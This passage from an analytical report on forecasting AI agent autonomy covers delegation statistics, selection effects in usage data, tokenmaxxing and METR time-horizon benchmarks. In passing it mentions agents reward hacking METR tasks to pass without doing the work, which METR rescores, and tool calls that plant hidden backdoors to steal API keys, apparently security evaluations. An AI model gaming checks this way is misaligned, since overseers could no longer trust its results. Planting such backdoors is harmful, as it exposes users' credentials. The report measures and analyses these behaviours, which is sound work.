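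Johnston and colleagues also found that the number of non-developers grew faster than the number of developers, with each group's size set to 1 on 1 August 2025, when Codex was a young product built for programmers. They classified people by their requests in the month before 11 June 2026, so a programmer who had switched mostly to writing documents by then would count as a non-developer from the start.

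People in most non-technical jobs still used Codex little. The average legal worker at OpenAI's business customers produced 1.9% of their output tokens (the units of text a model generates) in Codex and the rest in ChatGPT, compared with 26.8% in Codex for the average engineer. But Codex produced 17.6% of all legal workers' tokens combined, so a few of them used it heavily, an early sign that a per-user average doesn't show. It is uncertain whether their colleagues will follow, although non-technical departments inside OpenAI caught up with its engineers within months.

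### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic has a longer series on delegation in ordinary chats. It sorts conversations into automation, where Claude completes a task with little input from the user, and augmentation, where the user learns, gets feedback or refines the work together with Claude. A January summary by Anthropic (2026) gives these shares for Claude.ai:

| Sample | Augmentation | Automation |
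| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 55% | 41% |
| March 2025 | 55% | 42% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

The share of "directive" conversations, in which people hand over a task with minimal back-and-forth, rose from 27% in January to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Extending the January-to-August trend in automation overall would have given a forecast of about 52% for November, seven points above the actual figure of about 45%.

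Anthropic suggests that new features, including file creation and persistent memory, encouraged people to work more collaboratively. Another possible cause is that coding was moving out of chat. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March to 34% in November. If people took their most fully delegated coding work to Claude Code, automation in chat would fall even if they delegated more overall. This shift can't easily explain the whole reversal, because augmentation rose across many occupational categories.

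Anthropic still sees a slow underlying trend towards automation. But the evidence is a four-point rise between January and November, based on four one-week samples, and the August sample shows that a single week's result can be far from the trend.

In February 2026, Anthropic found that augmentation on Claude.ai had increased slightly again, but that users were also giving Claude more autonomy. Both can be true because the categories are only a rough guide to autonomy. For example, automation includes "feedback loops", so someone who has Claude edit an email and then repeatedly asks for a different tone still counts as automating. Automation also fell sharply in the API sample, perhaps because Claude Code, which people often steer as it works, had grown to a large share of that traffic.

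In chat, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had fewer directive conversations than newer users and refined their work with Claude more often. But in Claude Code, more experienced users auto-approved more. A forecaster therefore can't assume that users of every product will delegate more as they gain experience.

### Separating the mix from the delegation

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations score low, while apps, games and presentations score high. The scale measures discretion more than lack of supervision. An agent that translated documents unsupervised all night would still score low, because the original text largely determines the result.

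An average score can change because people bring different kinds of work or because they delegate the same work differently. Let wᵢ be the share of sessions devoted to work of kind i, and aᵢ the average autonomy in those sessions. If a prime marks the later period, the change in the overall average is

Σ (wᵢ′ − wᵢ) × (aᵢ + aᵢ′)/2 + Σ (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) × (wᵢ + wᵢ′)/2.

The first sum is the effect of the changing mix, and the second is the effect of changes within each kind of work. Here is an invented example with only two kinds:

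| Kind of work | Share before | Share after | Autonomy before | Autonomy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 80% | 50% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Documents | 20% | 50% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| All work | 100% | 100% | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The overall average doesn't change. The mix effect is −0.3 × 3.2 + 0.3 × 2.1 = −0.33, and the effect within the two kinds of work is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = +0.33. People delegated more in both kinds of work, but the shift toward documents, which involve less autonomy, cancelled out the increase. The split depends on the weights. The effect within kinds would be 0.36 using only the old shares and 0.30 using only the new ones.

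The same idea works for comparing products. Anthropic found that conversations in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the gap, or 0.25 points, came from people delegating the same tasks more fully. The rest came from a different mix of outputs.

For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Better models don't seem to be the main reason for such differences. Claude Code sessions used Opus, the more capable model class, far more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet.

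The two-thirds figure depends on how finely Anthropic divides the outputs. If the posts people write in Claude Code are mostly technical notes about their own code, while those in chat are mostly personal essays, some of the apparent difference in delegation comes from differences in the work. Still, the result suggests that autonomy could rise without a new model or new kinds of work if people moved from chat to an agent product and adopted the habits of its current users.

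### Where results are harder to check

Developers can often find out within seconds whether a code fix works by running tests. Johnston and colleagues describe AI output in software as "comparatively easy to verify". Lawyers can't test a contract this way, so delegation may grow more slowly in law than it did in software.

The study of Perplexity's agent Computer includes a simple model of this problem. Yang and colleagues assume that an agent has a higher fixed cost per task than a chatbot, because the user has to specify the job carefully and review the result, but a lower cost for each step of the work. If f is the fixed cost and m the cost per step, the agent is cheaper for tasks with more than

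s\* = (f_agent − f_chat) / (m_chat − m_agent)

steps. Suppose a chatbot takes one minute of the user's time to set up and five minutes per step, while an agent takes 21 minutes and then one minute per step. Delegation pays off above five steps. If the result takes 40 minutes longer to check, it pays off only above 15.

The assumption that review takes a fixed amount of time fits code with good tests better than it fits a long report. If the user has to check every step and each check takes four minutes, the time per step with the agent rises from one minute to five, and the agent saves no time however long the task is.

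People nevertheless use agents for much more than software. Software and IT made up only 13.8% of Computer queries, followed by finance and investing at 10.8%. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) found in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* that 55% of agent queries on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, were personal and 30% were professional. Over time, users tended to shift towards more cognitively demanding topics. But shopping was among the largest uses, and people can easily spot a wrong item in a basket, so Comet's popularity is weak evidence about work that is hard to check.

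The Computer study also has some evidence on quality. Users showed medium or high dissatisfaction after 1.3% of Computer queries, compared with 2.9% for Perplexity's Search product. A classifier judged dissatisfaction from signs such as corrections and retries in the user's next message, so it would miss errors the user didn't notice, which are most likely where results are hard to check. PPC Land notes that three of the study's four authors work at Perplexity.

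It is also unclear whether Computer users spent more of their effort on checking than Search users did. Requests to verify or revise the output made up 24.6% of follow-up messages in Computer and 23.6% in Search, a difference that could be noise. But Computer asked for the user's approval in about 24% of sessions, so many of these jobs weren't fully unattended.

Knowing the subject seems to matter more than being a programmer. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if a model judged it successful and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. The success rate was 15% for novice sessions and 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that produced code, it was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else.

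This suggests that agents could spread quickly among accountants and lawyers working in their own fields. It is less encouraging for people who use agents to work outside their field. People who used both Perplexity products worked outside their field more often in Computer than in Search. Comparing fields will also be difficult, because a written report has no tests to pass and the only evidence of success may be whether the user thanked the agent.

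Even in software, checking can become a bottleneck. LeadDev reports on an early study of users of the coding tool Cursor by Suproteem Sarkar, a researcher at the University of Chicago, in which nearly two thirds of first messages to the agent asked it to implement code. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* adds that more experienced developers were slightly more likely to plan before implementing, and that users who planned first accepted more of the agent's output.

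A later study with Sarkar followed developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that highly complex requests grew by 68% and simple ones by 22%. Developers first used better models for more of the same work and took on harder tasks only after four to six weeks. Requests for code review grew by 51% and for documentation by 62%, compared with 15% for interface styling. This pattern is consistent with people having more code to check and understand, but it also shows that they were giving some of the checking to the agent.

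More code doesn't lead to an equal increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that successive generations of AI tools raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work.

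Checking may not be the main obstacle everywhere, since agents are also less capable at some kinds of office work. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) gave web agents complex tasks that each required a finished product, and the best agent fully succeeded on fewer than 3%. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of general computer use, 44% of the tasks rated easy for people were hard for agents. Better models could fix this weakness without making the results easier to check.

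If checking agents' work is the main limit, agents should spread unevenly within each field, starting with easy-to-check tasks such as spreadsheets whose totals have to match. Scientists' use of Claude fits that pattern. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, data analysis made up 48.1% of Claude Code sessions in a study of research use, although Anthropic estimated that researchers spend only 27.6% of their time on it. Scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. But coding agents are also well suited to data analysis, so ease of checking may not be the reason.

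## Selection effects in usage data

If scientists bring data analysis to Claude because agents are good at it, their sessions will have a high success rate, but that rate is poor evidence of how well agents would do the rest of their work. This distortion is a selection effect, which arises when the people, tasks or sessions in the data are not a random sample of those a forecaster cares about. Usage data contain several selection effects, some of which bias a forecast upward and others downward.

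### People choose what to delegate

Every model gets the same tasks in METR's benchmark, but in ordinary use people choose which tasks to give an agent. Anthropic says this choice depends on whether they think the agent will succeed, how much effort it takes to set up the problem, and how much time they would save. METR similarly says that a high success rate in its own staff's transcripts doesn't show how well agents would do on the work that people kept for themselves.

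Success rates from usage data are probably too high as estimates for all work, because users choose which jobs to give an agent. This selection matters less for individual successes. An agent that finishes a two-day job unattended has shown that it can do that job, however carefully the user chose it.

The trend can mislead in the opposite direction. Here is an invented example:

| Human time for the job | Success with the old model | Success with the new model |
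| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 80% | 90% |
| 2 hours | 65% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 65% |

Users give the old model equal numbers of one-hour and two-hour jobs, and it completes 72.5% of them. They give the new model equal numbers of two-hour and four-hour jobs, and it also completes 72.5%. The new model would have completed 85% of the original jobs. A forecaster who looked only at the success rate would see no progress, even though the average job length had doubled from 1.5 to 3 hours.

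Anthropic's country data may show a selection effect. Countries whose users wrote more sophisticated prompts tended to have lower success rates, and Anthropic suggests that more educated populations may attempt harder tasks. Across US states, more sophisticated prompts were associated with higher success rates, but the association became insignificant after Anthropic controlled for other factors.

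People choose which jobs to bring to an AI even within a single category of work, so sorting the data by category doesn't remove the selection effect. METR (2026) discusses an estimate, based on chatbot transcripts sorted into O\*NET tasks, that Claude reduces task time by 80%. The saving applies to the jobs people brought to Claude. Other jobs under the same heading may benefit less, so METR thinks the economic gains calculated from this figure are probably too high.

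### When newcomers change the average

Suppose that 0.2% of established users' turns last more than 45 minutes, but only 0.02% of newcomers' turns do. If newcomers account for 10% of all turns, the overall share of long turns is

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 0.02% = 0.182%.

After a surge in sign-ups, newcomers account for 50% of turns, and the share becomes

0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 0.02% = 0.11%.

The share of long turns has fallen by 40%, although nobody has changed how they use the product.

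The 99.9th percentile also falls, by an amount that depends on the shape of the tail. If the share of turns longer than a given length falls to a quarter whenever that length doubles, the percentile drops from about 61 minutes to about 47.

Something similar may have happened in early 2026. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, while the 99.9th percentile of turn length fell from over 45 minutes to about 42. Under the tail shape and tenfold gap assumed above, people who joined after January could have caused the whole decline by producing about 14% of turns. They made up roughly half of all users, so they may well have produced more than that. In that case, the longest turns would have kept getting longer among the January users, and the new users would have hidden that growth.

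That calculation uses invented rates, so it shows only that dilution could have been large enough to cause the decline. Anthropic's other explanation, that people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work, could also account for some or all of it. Separate percentiles for people who joined before and after January would help distinguish the two effects.

Dilution can also reverse. If sign-ups slow and the newcomers in the example adopt the habits of established users, the share of long turns rises by more than 80%, from 0.11% to 0.2%. A forecast that extended the earlier decline would be far too low, and extending the recovery would soon give one that is too high.

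The mix of users can change for several reasons at once. On Claude.ai, Anthropic found that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The average US wage for the kinds of tasks people brought fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. More casual users had joined, students in some countries were on winter break, and coding was moving to the API.

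### Experience, calendar date and sign-up date

In Anthropic's data, new Claude Code users use auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who have reached 750 sessions. These are different groups of people, so the increase doesn't necessarily show what today's new users will do as they gain experience.

Anthropic's study, published on 18 February 2026, included only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day, including weekends. The curve therefore includes casual users at its left end but only very heavy users at its right end.

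The share of people using auto-approve can also change because some people stop using the product. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always use auto-approve and 80 never do. By 750 sessions, 10 people from the first group and 15 from the second remain. The share using auto-approve has risen from 20% to 40%, but nobody has changed a setting. Departures could instead lower the share, for example if people on auto-approve were more likely to quit after an agent deleted their files.

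The same problem affects success rates. Anthropic's controls only narrowed the gap between longer-standing Claude users and newer ones from about five percentage points to four, and they can't account for people who had already left, because those people have no conversations in the February 2026 sample.

Experience is also hard to separate from changes over time, because the calendar date is always the sign-up date plus the age of the account. Suppose the use of auto-approve rises by α for each month of experience, by β for each calendar month, and by γ for each month later that a person signed up. For an account that is a months old and opened in month c, the combined effect is

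αa + β(a + c) + γc = (α + β)a + (β + γ)c.

An analyst can estimate α + β and β + γ, but can't work out the three effects separately without further assumptions.

The forecast depends on whether auto-approve use rises because users gain experience or because models improve. Suppose it rises by four percentage points a month within each account. If experience is the only cause, the average across all users stays flat as long as the average account age doesn't change, whereas if better models are the cause, the average rises by four points a month.

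A useful check is to compare users whose first month was January with users whose first month was June, looking only at that first month. Both groups have had their accounts for about the same time, so a difference must come from the date or from the kind of person who signed up. Account age can still be misleading, because someone who has used Codex for a year looks like a beginner on their first day with Claude Code.

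### Which sessions enter the sample

Anthropic sampled API use by individual tool call, so jobs with many calls were more likely to enter the sample. In SyFI TraceLab's public records of coding sessions, the median session had 23 tool calls, the average was 92.3, and the 99th percentile was 1,262. The longest 1% of sessions must therefore contain at least 13% of all tool calls, more than the shorter half of sessions, which can contain at most 12.5%.

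This can greatly distort measures of oversight. Suppose a person supervises nine short jobs with ten tool calls each, while one long job makes 210 calls unattended. A person is involved in 90% of the jobs but only 30% of the calls. If the long job grows to 420 calls, the share of calls falls to 18%, while the share of jobs stays at 90%. An analyst could correct for this by giving each call in a long job less weight, but would need to know which calls belong together. Anthropic can't reliably determine that for API traffic.

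Some API traffic comes from tests, which Anthropic couldn't distinguish from production use. It believes many of the apparent attempts to steal data were evaluations. One high-risk group of tool calls, involving hidden backdoors for stealing API keys, had an average autonomy score of 8 out of 10. If security researchers ran more of these tests, risky autonomous activity would appear to grow even if no business had changed what it let agents do.

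Some uses never enter the data. Anthropic's November 2025 sample of chats came from the Free, Pro and Max plans and left out conversations that its systems had flagged as possible policy violations. OpenAI's estimates of task length cover only people who let the company train on their data, which probably excludes many who handle confidential work. Minimum counts set to protect privacy also remove some rare uses.

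The most important gap for forecasting autonomy is probably non-interactive use, such as scheduled agents. Missing data distorts a growth rate little if the missing share stays constant, but this share could grow. Suppose total unattended work triples from 100 to 300 hours while the scheduled share rises from 10% to 40%. A series that covers only interactive sessions would show hours only doubling, from 90 to 180.

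Each company also sees only the work that reaches its own models. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) describes growing interest in model routing, where software sends easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to more powerful models. If a customer starts sending its easy requests to a competitor, the tasks that the first company still sees will be harder on average and its success rate may fall, even though the customer's work hasn't changed.

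### Usage targets and padded activity

Some employers have encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by token use. Total use over 30 days exceeded 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per worker. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, some employees left agents running for hours just to increase their token counts.

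*'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard. Amazon had told them that token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several said they worried managers were watching it anyway. *The Pulse* (Gergely) describes developers inflating their use at Microsoft and Salesforce too.

Meta's leaderboard certainly existed. It came down two days after the news broke, and Fortune (2026) quotes a company statement that the employee who ran it had removed it voluntarily. The evidence for padding comes mainly from press accounts of what employees did, and how common the practice was is much less clear.

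Even a little padding could distort measurements of the longest runs. Suppose a million genuine turns have a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes and the tail shape from the newcomer example. Adding 500 pointless runs of several hours each would raise that percentile to about 64 minutes, although only one turn in 2,000 would be fake. The median would hardly change.

By summer 2026, some companies had started to reverse the pressure to use more AI. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T had limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, Meta was restraining spending on AI tools, and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. A consultant told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that token costs at the large businesses her firm advises had been doubling almost every other month. In guidelines issued in October, Amazon told engineers that using more tokens isn't the same as delivering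 more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

Usage targets would therefore have inflated some activity in the spring, while spending limits could have reduced genuine delegation later in the year. A forecaster who saw run times fall between May and November might conclude that people had lost confidence in agents, when their employers had only cut the budget. Comparing companies that changed their policies with companies that didn't would help distinguish budget cuts from a loss of confidence.

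### METR's productivity experiment

Experiments can also suffer from selection effects. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI sped up experienced open-source developers. It began a second trial that August, but concluded in a February 2026 update that the new data gave an unreliable estimate of AI's effect (METR, 2026).

The second trial involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

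| Developers | Change in task time when METR allowed AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Developers from the original trial who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits in the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Random assignment makes the two conditions comparable only for the people and tasks that enter the trial. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI.

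Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and that AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true time saving is 20%. If the developer keeps two of those four out of the trial, the measured saving will be 12.5%. If the developer keeps out all four, it will be zero.

METR therefore thinks its raw results probably understate the speedup. Rising expectations of AI may not fully explain the refusals, since METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. This fits METR's view that the trial lost the tasks where AI would have helped most, although it can't show how large the speedup on those tasks would have been.

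The trial measured speed, but its missing data matter for autonomy as well. METR believes it lost many of the most active AI users, who probably also give agents the most freedom. Some of those who stayed worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

Surveys can include people who refuse to work without AI, but they depend on self-assessment. METR (2026) surveyed people on how much AI increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew that developers had overestimated their gains in the past.

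### Ways to correct for selection

A company can follow a fixed group of accounts so that newcomers don't dilute the series. In the earlier example, long turns would stay at 0.2% of established users' turns throughout the surge. But everyone in the group gains experience, so its average may rise faster than the average for the whole product. The company also has to keep reporting how many members have left, since those who remain may be the most satisfied. Starting a new group every quarter would show whether newer users follow the same path.

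Reweighting keeps all current users in the data but holds their mix constant. If newcomers always receive their original weight of 10%, the share of long turns stays at 0.182% after the surge. Reweighting works only for characteristics that the company records, and it can't restore groups that are missing entirely, such as scheduled agents when the data covers only interactive sessions.

Large weights also make estimates noisier. Suppose lawyers account for 1% of a sample of 10,000 sessions but 10% of the population a forecaster cares about. Correcting for this gives each lawyer's session about 11 times the weight of a non-lawyer's session. The weighted sample is then roughly as precise as an unweighted sample of 5,500.

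Outsiders can do some reweighting if companies publish results by group. In June, Anthropic began publishing separate monthly figures for the API. But it combined chat with Cowork, an agent, so people moving from chat to Cowork could still look like a change in how everyone uses Claude.

A constant set of tasks removes the effect of people choosing different work, but the result depends on which tasks the analyst chooses. METR compares the tasks people did before they had AI with the tasks they do now. For either set, it defines uplift as

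Σ t⁰x / Σ t¹x,

where x is the number of tasks of each kind, and t⁰ and t¹ are the times that one such task takes without and with AI.

Suppose a developer used to fix eight bugs a day, each taking an hour. AI cuts the time to fix a bug to half an hour and the time to build a dashboard from ten hours to one. The developer now fixes eight bugs and builds four dashboards a day. The uplift is 2 for the old set of tasks and 6 for the new set. Agent transcripts contain only the new set, so estimates based on them tend towards 6.

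A company could measure capability by rerunning the same past jobs with each new model. In this section's first example, the success rate would then rise from 72.5% to 85% instead of staying flat. But the jobs become less informative as models learn to solve all of them. Reruns also can't show how much autonomy people would allow, because nobody is there to answer the agent's questions or interrupt it.

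Random assignment can show the effect of a new model or setting. A company could randomly start half of its new accounts in Manual mode and the other half in auto mode, then compare all the accounts in each half, including those of people who later change the setting. Suppose 30% of the first half and 80% of the second end up using auto mode, and the longest daily run averages 12 minutes across the first half and 15 across the second. Starting accounts in auto mode then adds three minutes on average. If it affects only the people it moves to auto mode, half of the users, it adds about six minutes to their average.

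The same method works for models, but a short trial could mislead. In the study of 500 companies using Cursor, developers took four to six weeks to move on to harder tasks after getting a better model. A two-week trial might therefore show a higher success rate, while a three-month trial might show the same success rate as before, but on harder tasks.

Assigning people, rather than individual tasks, to a model or setting gives them time to adapt and stops them from choosing which tasks go into each condition. But it requires more participants for the same precision, and METR warns that it can make people even less willing to take part if one group has to work entirely without AI. Comparing two models or two defaults avoids that problem because both groups keep their agents. However, companies can only run such trials within limits they already consider safe, so they will learn less about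 the most autonomous uses.

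## Benchmark time horizons and what usage adds to them

Benchmarks avoid most of these selection effects, and they can show what a model can do before users learn to rely on it. Many forecasts of AI progress extend the trend in METR's time horizon. But the time horizon measures capability, so it helps predict autonomy only if people delegate the work that models can do.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

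*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

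An agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. METR looks for reward hacks, in which the agent gets a passing score without really doing the task, and rescores those runs where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

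P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

which for 80% gives h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), AXRP's interview with a METR researcher. Its 80% horizon would be about 72 minutes if β were 1, but only 29 minutes if β were 0.6. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of how reliable an agent must be before people let it work unsupervised. People might accept 50% for a job they can easily rerun, but probably not for changes to a live online shop.

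A model can also succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who learn which tasks it reliably completes can delegate those with confidence, even though the benchmark average is unimpressive.

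METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. By that rule, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a thousand one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task. An agent that fixes small bugs all night could therefore produce a very long run in the usage data without doing any task that METR would count as long.

### How fast the horizon is growing

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Later estimates are faster:

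| Period | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to early 2026 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| 2023 to early 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first and fourth rows come from the analysis around METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an expanded version of the benchmark. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). The choice of growth rate matters a lot, since a horizon of 40 hours would reach about 145 hours in a year at the slowest rate in the table and 400 hours at the fastest.

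In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis treating human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which can't be tested without more data.

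The logistic curve is probably not responsible for the trend. In a discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee wrote that many other curves give the same exponential growth. But equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models and let the data determine how difficulty for AI varies with human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

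### Longer tasks and other measures

Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated.

The estimates become much less certain as agents saturate the benchmark, because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent completes almost everything, the data can rule out a short horizon but hardly distinguish 20 hours from 60. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

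METR published its next update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

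In January, before she saw the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40. A working week is roughly 40 hours, so the outcome is near the top of her range. This suggests that a forecaster who knew the benchmark well and extended its trend, with some allowance for acceleration, would still have been too cautious, though the test isn't entirely fair because the tasks have changed.

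Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The benchmark has therefore lost some of its advantage over usage data, where a model estimates the human time from a transcript. The benchmark still has independent scoring and a fixed set of tasks.

Measuring time horizons with benchmarks may stop being worthwhile for tasks that take people more than a few days. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most jobs that take people more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained. It lists observational data and AI judges that estimate task difficulty among the possible replacements.

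METR has been trying other measures. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group had achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Active working time measures human attention, so it is closer to what a user notices than task difficulty is, but the pilot covered only one task.

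The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another measure, which compares the costs of human and AI work. METR applied it to a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% improvement had taken people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, and let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on the same problem. The models made only small improvements, but they started from code that people had already optimised heavily, and the human figure is very uncertain.

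### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that software can check, and they require no knowledge of a particular company or codebase. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone familiar with the project. The web-shop repair might take a freelancer an hour but the shop's regular developer 20 minutes.

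METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers.

Horizons also differ between fields. METR found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, but from different starting levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A forecast for accounting agents therefore can't use the software horizon, although it might use the software growth rate.

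The judgement tasks in the November suite show how far some abilities lag behind. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Results from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to estimate a trend.

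Results from real work at AI companies are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for agents in its own research. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

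In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Naam puts the time horizon for real work at an 80% success rate at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes inside Google. On METR's scale, the estimates for the same models are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predict.

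These ratios need some care because the METR horizons on the benchmark side are converted from scores on Epoch AI's general capability index, not measured directly. The 80% threshold also makes the real-work horizon look especially short. If a curve of METR's form passes through 80% at 16 minutes and 46% at about three hours, its 50% point is a little over two hours. This assumes that the two OpenAI figures describe the same models and similar tasks.

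Impossible requests can also greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of employees' requests are impossible for any agent, perhaps because a file is missing, the agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With β at 0.6, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of ten. Naam lists impossible requests among readers' objections.

Even so, two hours is much shorter than a working week. The objections cast more doubt on Naam's exact ratios than on the conclusion that a benchmark horizon overstates the length of ordinary jobs an agent can reliably finish. A measurement used to forecast autonomy should also include missing files and vague instructions, because people who delegate real jobs have to deal with them.

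### Three quantities that all come in hours

Usage data and benchmarks both produce figures in minutes and hours, which makes them easy to confuse.

| Quantity | Web-shop repair | Published example | What can distort it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
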